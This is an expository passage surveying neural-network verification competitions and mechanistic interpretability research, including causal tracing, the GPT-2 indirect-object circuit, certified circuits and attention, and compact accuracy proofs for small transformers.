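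The LSNC-ReLU benchmark applies this idea to a drone that moves in two dimensions. Its network has 275 parameters, fewer than any other in the table and fewer than ARC's 432, but most verifiers could not settle most of its 80 problems within the half-minute limit. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, proving 68 properties and refuting 12. The next best verifiers, NNV and PyRAT, refuted 9 and 8 properties and proved none.

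The proposers replaced the drone's real equations of motion, which are not made of ReLUs, with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the approximation. A guarantee for the drone itself would also require a bound on the difference between the network and the real equations.

Controllers that use a camera raise a similar issue. The LinearizeNN benchmark includes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates each image from four numbers, so the verifier doesn't have to treat every pixel as a separate input. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has 203,000 parameters, and most of the tools that entered settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from the permitted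 numbers, but a real camera may produce others.

### Wrong and disputed proofs

Verifiers can have bugs. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team supplied 50 false properties of a network with 1.7 million parameters, with counterexamples that ordinary attacks would be unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18. The main scoring method credited these false proofs as correct. The organisers also tried a method that tolerated rounding errors of up to a millionth in the counterexamples, which added 12 wrong answers for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA.

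The same change affected the CIFAR-100 results. In 2025, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, far more than α,β-CROWN, but 19 of them count as wrong under the alternative scoring. A "verified" result in the contest is not always a proof, because NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, as Kaulen and colleagues note, and another entrant, SobolBox, can declare a property true without proving it.

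In 2026 the organisers introduced stricter checks. A counterexample must now satisfy the input condition exactly. If rounding leaves its output short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still receives full points, but a rival verifier that claims a proof is not penalised, so two contradictory answers can both earn points. This appears to have happened on a cruise-control benchmark of 50 problems. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Adding either tool's counterexamples to the proofs gives 51, one more than the number of problems.

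The leading tools made few detected mistakes that year. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the regular track, and PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58, although these figures include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. In the long term, the organisers plan to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the verifier.

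### Benchmarks and the networks people use

Many of the benchmark networks are simplified versions of what people would deploy, as their proposers acknowledge. The vision transformers have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use a different normalisation step from the usual one. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. An object-detection benchmark uses a version of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. Another benchmark uses networks that look up records in a database. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, but verifiers could not easily handle the switch between them, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead.

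These simplifications are a serious weakness if the aim is to learn what verifiers could do for the original systems. A proof about the small detector does not apply to YOLOv2 or show that the same method would work on it.

Some useful networks are small enough to verify. An aircraft advisory system or a controller with a few inputs does not need billions of parameters, and if the verified network is the one that runs, the results do not have to carry over to a larger one. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate how long an aircraft component will last, because aviation authorities will expect strong evidence before they approve machine learning in safety-critical functions. One type of property requires the estimate to change in the right direction when certain measurements get worse. In 2026, seven verifiers settled all 62 problems, with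 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

Power grid operators could also use neural networks. They have to solve a difficult optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce, and a network can predict the solution quickly. The prediction may break physical or safety limits, so a verifier tries to bound the worst violation when demand varies around a known case. On networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 63 of 69 such problems in 2025 and 68 in 2026.

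A small network can also be part of a larger system. The safeNLP networks could act as filters for a chatbot, and one of them recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, which the network of about 4,000 parameters then classifies. To allow for different wordings, the benchmark uses variants of each sentence and the smallest box that contains all of their numbers. The property to verify is that the network gives the right class everywhere in the box.

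The proposers had trained the networks to withstand such changes, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved the property for only 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because a box also contains points between and around the variants. A proof for a box does not cover a new wording that the language model places outside it. The verifier examines only the small classifier, so the guarantee for the whole filter depends on how the much larger, unverified language model represents the sentence.

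## Whether circuits found by causal tracing are right, and can be certified

A verifier can prove what a network does without showing how. Interpretability researchers often use causal tracing to find the parts responsible for a behaviour. They change activations inside the network and observe how the output changes. The parts that affect the output form the circuit. Researchers can use this method on networks too large to verify or reverse-engineer completely, including large language models, so it matters whether the circuits it finds are right.

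### Restoring one activation at a time

Bollig's first network, which returns the larger of its two inputs, is small enough to trace by hand:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂), c = ReLU(−x₂), output = a + b − c

The procedure begins with two runs. The clean run uses an ordinary input, here 3 and 2, and the researcher stores every activation. The corrupted run uses a similar input that gives a different answer, here 1 and 2. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, each time restoring one activation to its clean value:

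| Run | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (3 and 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Corrupted (1 and 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted, a restored | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Corrupted, b restored | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted, c restored | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The effect of a component is the share of the lost output that it brings back:

effect = (output with the component restored − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

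Neuron a scores 1 and the other two score 0, so a carries the information that differs between the two inputs. Neuron b scores 0 only because both inputs give it the same value. It still supplies 2 of the clean run's output of 3, and setting it to zero there would cut the output to 1.

With n components, this takes n + 2 runs for each pair of inputs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of neurons, so it has 156 components and needs 158 runs per pair. Researchers often want to trace individual connections too. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these, because every component can read what all earlier ones added to the residual stream, and each head uses it in three ways, to determine what to look for, what to match against and what to copy. There are 2¹⁵⁶, or about 10⁴⁷, possible groups of components.

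A shortcut uses gradients, which training already relies on. One backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation, and the effect of restoring an activation is then roughly

(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass therefore give estimates for every component or connection at once. The estimates are exact if the rest of the network is linear, but they can be wrong when a ReLU switches on or off. In the example, restoring the input x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the output by 1. At the corrupted input, neuron a is off and the gradient is 0, so the estimated change is 0. At the clean input the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 2. Averaging the gradient over many points between the two inputs gives the right answer here, but it takes more runs.

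Even exact scores can mislead if components interact. For example, a network might compute 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q), where p and q are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Restoring either of them in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, so each seems to account for the whole effect. But removing either one from the clean run changes nothing, so each also seems unnecessary. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this problem for smooth networks. If two small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ reach the same component, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by about Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, a term that a list of separate scores omits. Here Q describes the curvature of everything downstream.

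### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presented the most studied circuit in a language model. The paper examined how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which one of two people gives the other something, such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The next word should be Mary, the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the other in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average lead was 3.56 logits, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

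A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. For the corrupted runs, Wang and colleagues used the same sentences with three different names, so no name was repeated. They worked backwards from the output with a variant of causal tracing called path patching, which changes what one head sends to one destination without changing its effects on other heads.

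They first found three heads that directly raise the score of the right name. These "name movers" attend to Mary and copy what they find there. They then looked for what directs the name movers to Mary, and found four heads that steer them away from John. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect John's second appearance. The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. They also used the circuit to predict that repeating Mary as well as John would confuse the model, because the circuit relies on spotting the repeated name. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas with an extra sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. This is better evidence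 than the 87%, because these sentences weren't used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of them without the circuit.

However, the circuit is incomplete. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. As with p and q in the example above, restoring or removing one head at a time can easily miss such backups.

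Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test called completeness. If someone removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, the two should still perform alike. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the researchers tested a sample. Removing random subsets, or all the heads of one type, revealed no serious difference. But when they searched for bad cases, they found subsets whose removal made the two leads differ by up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire original lead. The blocks of neurons also remain unexplained. The researchers left them in place throughout, although the model could not do the task when every block except the first was knocked out.

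The tests used to evaluate circuits have flaws. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one. A circuit can also pass every test, including one for unnecessary parts, and still contain a smaller circuit that passes them all.

### How the test affects the score

The figure of 87% depends on several decisions that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the indirect-object circuit and changed the method one step at a time:

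| Decision | Original test | Alternative | Score under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to replace | whole heads | single connections | higher |
| What to replace it with | an average over three-name sentences | the value from one such sentence | lower |
| Which words to treat separately | each position in the sentence | all positions alike | lower |
| How to average | divide the average leads | average the percentages | higher |

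Some combinations gave scores below 0% or above 100%. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because the circuit then prefers the right name more strongly than the whole model does. The median was well over 100% in the test that replaced single connections and treated each position separately. Miller and colleagues consider this test the closest match to the original paper's claims.

The choice in the last row of the table can change the score a great deal. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Scores on real sentences also varied widely. Even with a single method, the middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average but badly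 on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct algorithm was known. One of them computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input, so swapping in a value from another input changes nothing and the connection seems irrelevant. If the test uses zero instead, the network breaks and the connection seems essential, much as with neuron b in Bollig's network. An earlier comparison scored three automatic search methods against the circuit that zeros would give, although the methods used values from other inputs, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that values from other inputs would give, all three were perfect.

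Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore disappears once researchers specify their question. Researchers who replace activations with zeros are looking for everything the network needs to produce a name at all, while those who use averages over similar sentences are looking only for how it chooses between names. But this doesn't explain why one method gives such different scores on different sentences.

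Circuits are also hard to check in networks that nobody has compiled. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to pick out the connections in a circuit and tested it on 16 small transformers that had been specially trained to keep a known circuit. Its median score was 0.946, where 1 means every connection in the circuit ranks above every connection outside it and 0.5 is chance. They know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit to compare with for ordinary transformers.

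### When several circuits fit

There may be no single correct circuit. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues, who searched tiny networks exhaustively and found many circuits that fit equally well. Several circuits can carry out the same algorithm, and several algorithms can describe the same circuit.

An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, is small enough to search by hand. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has six components:

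v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The network combines all six components with "exclusive or" (⊕), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Since anything combined with itself gives 0, most of the components cancel and the output is always x₂. Of the 64 subsets of the components, 16 also compute x₂ without error.

Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades:

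| Grade | Requirement for a circuit that works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The second example is locally minimal because removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks it, although removing both leaves v₁, which works by itself. The usual search method starts with the whole network and deletes one component at a time as long as the circuit still works. Here it can delete v₆, but then it stops at five components because deleting any one of them would break the circuit, even though v₁ alone would be enough.

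Five circuits in this network are subset-minimal: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. A researcher who found v₁ would say that the network copies x₂, while one who found v₂ and v₄ would say that it combines two signals to cancel x₁. Both circuits predict the output perfectly, but neither describes the whole computation, since the network computes all six values and most of them cancel.

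Because of this ambiguity, Sun and Toneva compare networks without identifying the algorithms they use. They applied their similarity measure to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 models and in Pythia, a family of open language models. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the evidence is not fully independent, because they created variants of each model by altering the parts outside those same circuits.

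### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

The weakest grade of minimality is easy to reach. Suppose we remove GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections one by one in some order. The behaviour is intact at the start and gone by the end, so at some point removing one more connection must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 15 tests. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced this procedure. Reaching local minimality may take as many tests as the square of the number of connections, which is over a billion.

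Finding the smallest circuit is much harder. Adolfi and colleagues analysed many versions of the problem for ordinary layered networks without attention. They proved that many are intractable, and that settling for an approximately smallest circuit often doesn't help. Limiting one aspect of the network doesn't always help either. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the running time grows very fast only with one chosen quantity, such as the number of layers, and moderately with everything else. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLUs, but many circuit problems are not fixed-parameter tractable in the network or circuit features that Adolfi and colleagues considered. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) similarly found that questions about explaining a network's decisions can be hard even if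 the network has few layers.

*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that it is PSPACE-hard to find the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour with all the others switched off, or even a set within a certain factor of that size. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard is worse than NP-hard. But the paper models biological circuits with feedback loops, and merely simulating those is PSPACE-hard. A transformer is easy to run, so the result is weak evidence about transformers.

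These are all worst-case results, like the hardness results for verification, so they don't show that circuits in trained networks are usually hard to find. They also don't rule out exhaustive search in very small networks. With 20 components there are only about a million subsets, and a computer can test each one on a small set of inputs.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Another weakness of causal tracing is that it tests a circuit only on chosen inputs. Hadad and colleagues address this by using a verifier to prove that the circuit agrees with the network throughout a continuous region around those inputs.

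To do this, they combine two networks into one. The first half is the original network, and the second is a copy in which everything outside the circuit is fixed at some value, such as zero. Both halves receive the same input. The verifier, in their case α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

Suppose someone proposes neurons a and b as the circuit in Bollig's network and sets c to zero. The full network outputs a + b − c and the circuit outputs a + b, so they differ by c. At the inputs 3 and 0.05, c is 0 and the two outputs match exactly. But if each input can move by 0.1, x₂ can fall to −0.05 and c becomes 0.05, so a verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 would reject the circuit. Around 3 and 0.5, it would accept the same circuit, because x₂ stays positive and c stays at 0.

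For inputs near 3 and 0.5, both outputs range from 2.9 to 3.1, so a verifier that bounded them separately could prove only that they differ by at most 0.2. In the paired network, both outputs depend on the same input, so the verifier can use the fact that they rise and fall together.

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four sets of image classifiers by deleting one part at a time. The parts were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (shared sets of weights) for the rest. One version of the search kept a deletion if the circuit still matched the network on sampled images, and the other kept it only if the verifier could prove a match throughout the region.

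| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

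The certified circuits held in 100% of cases by design, since the search rejected every deletion that the verifier could not certify. The results for the sampled circuits are more informative. On MNIST, about four in five of them stopped matching the network somewhere in the region around the images used to find them. The certified circuits had only about three more neurons on average, so the sampled ones were probably missing a few parts that matter for nearby inputs. Certification took about 2,000 times as long as sampling.

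A second guarantee addresses Miller and colleagues' criticism that the result depends on the replacement values. The verifier lets the parts outside the circuit take any values they could have for some input in the region, instead of fixing them at zero or an average. Among the MNIST circuits, 58% of those found with zeros and 56% of those found with averages passed this test. The certified circuits were slightly smaller this time, with 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20.

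Combining the two guarantees can also make the search more reliable. In the exclusive-or example, the one-at-a-time search got stuck because v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that if a circuit has both guarantees over suitable regions, adding more components cannot break it. The one-at-a-time search then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

They can also sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. If removing a group of components breaks the whole network's behaviour, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Suppose the verifier finds three such groups: A and B, B and C, and D alone. The smallest set with a member of each is B and D, so every working circuit needs at least two components, and if B and D work, no smaller circuit exists. Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete in general, but existing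 solvers can often find it. In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues considered only groups of up to three components, which gives a lower bound on circuit size that some of their circuits reached.

The guarantees cover inputs close to a small batch of images, and each batch has its own circuit. They don't show which of several working circuits is right, or what a circuit's neurons represent. The method also depends on the verifier, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models.

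### Solver-checked circuits in transformers

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, brings certification to language tasks. Somani began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters that chooses the right closing quotation mark or bracket. There are 128 possible inputs for each task. The circuit for quotation marks has three connections and the one for brackets has six. A solver proved four things about each:

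- It makes the same choice as a short reference program on every input.
- Changes that are irrelevant to the task don't affect its choice.
- Each connection is necessary for at least one input.
- Small changes to the final residual stream never alter its choice.

There are so few inputs that a computer could check the first property by running the circuit on all of them, as Somani acknowledges. A proof is more useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many changes.

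Somani then took a model the size of GPT-2 small and removed its normalisation steps, which make verification harder. Ordinary circuit discovery on this model found a bracket circuit, chosen on 256 prompts, that was right on 247 of 256 new ones. A second circuit, chosen on 512 prompts, was right on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512. In most interpretability papers, these results would count as successes, but a single exception makes a proof impossible.

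Somani therefore changed the model again, replacing an attention head with one that sets its attention by a fixed rule, using only the tokens and their positions. He then adjusted only the new rule's weights. The resulting circuit has three connections, which run from the input through the first block of neurons and the new head to the output. It has all four properties on 1,280 listed prompts, and the check took 67 seconds.

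Without normalisation, the last property is simple to prove. The lead of the right mark over the wrong one is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream. If no number changes by more than ε, the lead can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, with a lead of 0.07 and weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the right mark stays ahead as long as ε is below 0.07/3.5 = 0.02. For the real circuit, the lowest such limit over the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

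Somani notes that the proof covers only the modified model, and only whether a single or a double quotation mark scores higher. It doesn't extend to prompts outside the list, where the solver found a counterexample. Backup routes are also a problem here, because the three connections are enough to do the task but the full model has another way to do it. Even before the new rule was in place, disabling the two heads that Somani had initially selected left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct.

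### Certified attention

Interpretability researchers often describe an attention head by what it attends to, for example "this head attends to the earlier copy of a repeated name". Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave the model unchanged and address a narrower question with proofs, namely whether such a description stays true for every small change to the numbers that represent the input.

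The method uses the fact that attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose the weights of three positions are known to lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges don't prove that the first position has the most weight, since the first two weights could both be 0.5. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second. For the first layer, the method can also keep the exact product that determines each attention score, which standard verifiers replace with loose linear bounds.

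Zhang and colleagues applied the method to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had identified as detectors of repeated names. Both heads fit that label on unchanged inputs, though head 0.10 attended most to the earlier copy of the name in all 60 test sentences and head 0.1 did so in 36. When each number in the input could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified that head 0.10 would still do this on all 60 sentences, but it could certify head 0.1 on only one.

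The certificates cover only changes too small to replace even one word. When the changes were four times as large, at 0.002, the method could certify neither head on any sentence. According to the paper, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour.

The method also becomes less effective in larger and deeper models. The table shows how often it certified that the most-attended position stays the same, and how often a search for counterexamples found none. If the certificates are correct, the true share of cases where it stays the same lies between the two figures.

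| Model | Parameters | Layer | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | about 4 million | second | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | first | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | second | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | second | 41.1% | 90.9% |

Each example took about 2,700 seconds on GPT-2 medium. Beyond the first layer, "certified" is also too strong, because the certificates rely on an error estimate from samples, which is not a proof. The error arises because the method treats the earlier layers as roughly linear to limit the computation. Zhang and colleagues multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, and they found no wrong certificate in 450 tests.

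A certificate of stable attention also doesn't show that a head matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer with 1,218 parameters to detect repeated tokens and compared two of its heads. The head with more stable attention was less useful, because the task requires attention to move when the input changes. Removing that head left the model 100% accurate under attack, while removing the other reduced its accuracy to 90% under the stronger attacks. Over 20 training runs, using the certificates to choose which head to remove gave an average accuracy of 84.5% under attack, compared with 78.5% for a standard gradient-based method.

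## Whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter

Somani and Hadad and colleagues used proofs to check interpretations. Gross and colleagues instead used an interpretation to write proofs. They wanted to know whether understanding a network lets people prove how accurate it is with less computation. They call proofs that take less computation "compact".

In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (March 2025), Jason Gross explained that a proof is compact if a computer can check it quickly. The time people spend studying the network beforehand doesn't count. Anyone can prove that a network is right at least 0% of the time without running it, and running it on half of the possible inputs can prove a lower bound of at most 50%. Understanding the network helps only if it gives a better bound for the same amount of computation.

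Each proof pairs a program, which computes a number from a network's weights, with a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. A proof strategy written for one network therefore gives a valid lower bound on the accuracy of any other network of the same design, although the bound may be useless, such as 0%. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies and tried them on 151 networks with different random starting points.

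### What the networks compute

All 151 networks are the four-token transformers described at the start, with one layer, one attention head and 64 possible tokens. The researchers trained each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible ones. On average, the networks pick the largest number in 99.92% of sequences.

They do this in the way described earlier, by attending more to larger numbers and copying them. Gross and colleagues split the output into three paths. One determines where the head attends, one determines what it copies, and one runs from the last token straight to the output without passing through the head. If we ignore the order of the tokens, each path reduces to a table with 64 rows and 64 columns:

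- The attention table has a row for each possible last token and a column for each token it might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, and the entries rise by about 1.24 from one column to the next. Attention weights are exponentials of these entries, and e^1.24 is about 3.4, the factor given earlier.
- The copying table shows how attending to a number changes the score of every possible answer. Attending to 40, for example, raises the score of 40 the most. This fails for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger.
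- The direct table has only small entries.

The order of the tokens hardly matters. When the researchers removed its influence on attention, the average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Three proofs about the same networks

The table compares three of the proofs. The last column gives the bound, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Proved accuracy |
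|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the answer comes from attending to one token | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | attention depends on the size of the attended number and hardly at all on the last token | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The fourth column gives the researchers' measure of how much about the network they still have to look up rather than understand. Brute force treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total.

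The cubic proof relies on an attention head taking a weighted average, which can't be worse than its worst input. To cover the sequence 5, 58, 12, 60, the researchers can therefore check simpler sequences that keep the 60 and fill other places with copies of a single number, such as 58, 58, 58, 60 and 12, 12, 12, 60. If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original right. Each simple sequence contains at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), so there are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations. For each combination, the researchers also assume the least favourable order.

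The bound drops because the simple sequences can be harder than the real ones. With the average factor of 3.4 per step, the head puts about 77% of its attention on the 60 in the sequence 5, 59, 12, 60, but only 53% in 59, 59, 59, 60. If a network fails on the harder sequence, the researchers must also count the easier one as a failure, even if the network gets it right.

The sub-cubic proof doesn't have enough computation to check every combination of three numbers. The researchers instead choose a gap, say 6, and treat all numbers at least 6 below the largest as one group. They assume that the group draws as much attention and does as much damage as any member could, even if the two maximums come from different numbers. Any sequence with a number inside the gap counts as wrong. With a gap of 6, this rule alone counts about 28% of all sequences as wrong. A smaller gap excludes fewer sequences,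 but it lets the group draw more attention away from the largest number, so the remaining sequences are harder to prove. The actual program uses different gaps for different cases.

Some avoidable loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one path adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but taking the worst case of each path separately gives 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the worst case. This step raises the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

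The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. It needs only one fact about the network, and Gross told Filan that surprisingly little detail is enough to get this far. The sub-cubic proof uses much more of the interpretation, but it is only another 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

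Understanding a network helps more when the input sequences are longer. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

Gross and colleagues also found that a more accurate interpretation leads to a better bound. Some of their strategies replace the attention table with its main pattern, a single row repeated 64 times. The proved accuracy tends to be higher in networks where this pattern is more dominant. The relationship is moderate. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance explains 41% of the variation in proved accuracy between networks. The bounds assume exact arithmetic, and the researchers left rounding errors to future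 work.

### Why small errors add up

The main pattern in the attention table is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Gross says that replacing the whole table with this pattern probably improves the network's performance. The rest of the table therefore does nothing by the standards of causal tracing.

A proof requires more than an explanation does, because it has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the most harmful values possible. Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows. An explanation would normally describe the processes that cause growth, but a proof would also have to rule out every poison that could stop it.

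Researchers can directly measure what remains of the attention table after removing its main pattern, but the table is a product of four smaller tables of weights, and multiplying them takes much of the computation that the researchers want to save. It takes less computation to remove the main pattern from each of the four tables and limit the effect of the remainders when multiplied together.

Suppose, for example, that every leftover entry is 0.1 or −0.1, with random signs. Each entry in the product of two tables is a sum of 32 terms, because the residual stream has 32 numbers. With random signs, most of these terms cancel, and the sum is typically √32 times as large as one term. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the sum is 32 times as large as one term.

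| Tables multiplied | Typical size of an entry | Largest possible size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.28 |

Neighbouring numbers differ by about 1.24 in the attention table, so an error of 0.018 would be harmless, but an error of 3.28 could make the head attend more to the wrong number. The true error is small, but ruling out the large one requires either multiplying out the tables or finding a reason for the cancellation.

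Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise". In the real networks, the worst-case error for all four tables was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was worthless. A more careful method of bounding the noise proved an accuracy of at least 31.6%, and a proof that used more computation on the attention table proved at least 67.5%.

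Filan asked why they don't just multiply the tables, which doesn't take much compute even in large models. Gross agreed, but pointed out that this stops working when there are ReLUs or other nonlinear steps between the tables. The researchers would then have to consider all the ways those steps could interact, which is about as much work as running the network on every input.

### Neurons as strips under a curve

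In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach from the four-token transformer, which has no ReLUs, to a network that has them. They chose the pizza method of modular addition and trained transformers with constant attention to add modulo 59. Earlier researchers had shown that the 512 neurons turn waves at half the required angle, w(a + b)/2, into waves at the full angle, w(a + b). But they had shown this by trying every input, which did not explain how the neurons do it.

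Yip and colleagues found the answer by comparing each neuron's input and output weights. Every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own shift, φ, along the wave. The shift in its output weights is almost exactly 2φ. A neuron's contribution to the score of answer c is therefore proportional to

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by cutting it into strips, with one neuron for each strip. The exact area, with φ running once around the circle, is

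⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the right answer, where the exact area is 0.667. Twelve evenly spaced neurons would approximate it as 0.715, and 24 would give 0.678. In the network the paper examines most closely, more than a hundred neurons share each frequency.

This explanation leads to a short proof because the curve can't be very steep. After the researchers set aside the linear part of the ReLU, which they can handle exactly, the slope is never more than 2. The height at the point where a neuron samples the curve is therefore off by at most 2d at a distance d from that point. Adding up these possible errors takes one pass through the neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every a, b and c at once.

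The guarantee is weak, though. The actual error was between 3% and 5% of the average size of the area, but the proved limit was between 48% and 70%. In the real network, strips that are too high largely cancel out strips that are too low. Yip and colleagues don't know why the strips cancel so well, so they have to assume that all the errors point the same way. Their result also bounds only the error of the neurons' calculation, not how often the network answers correctly.

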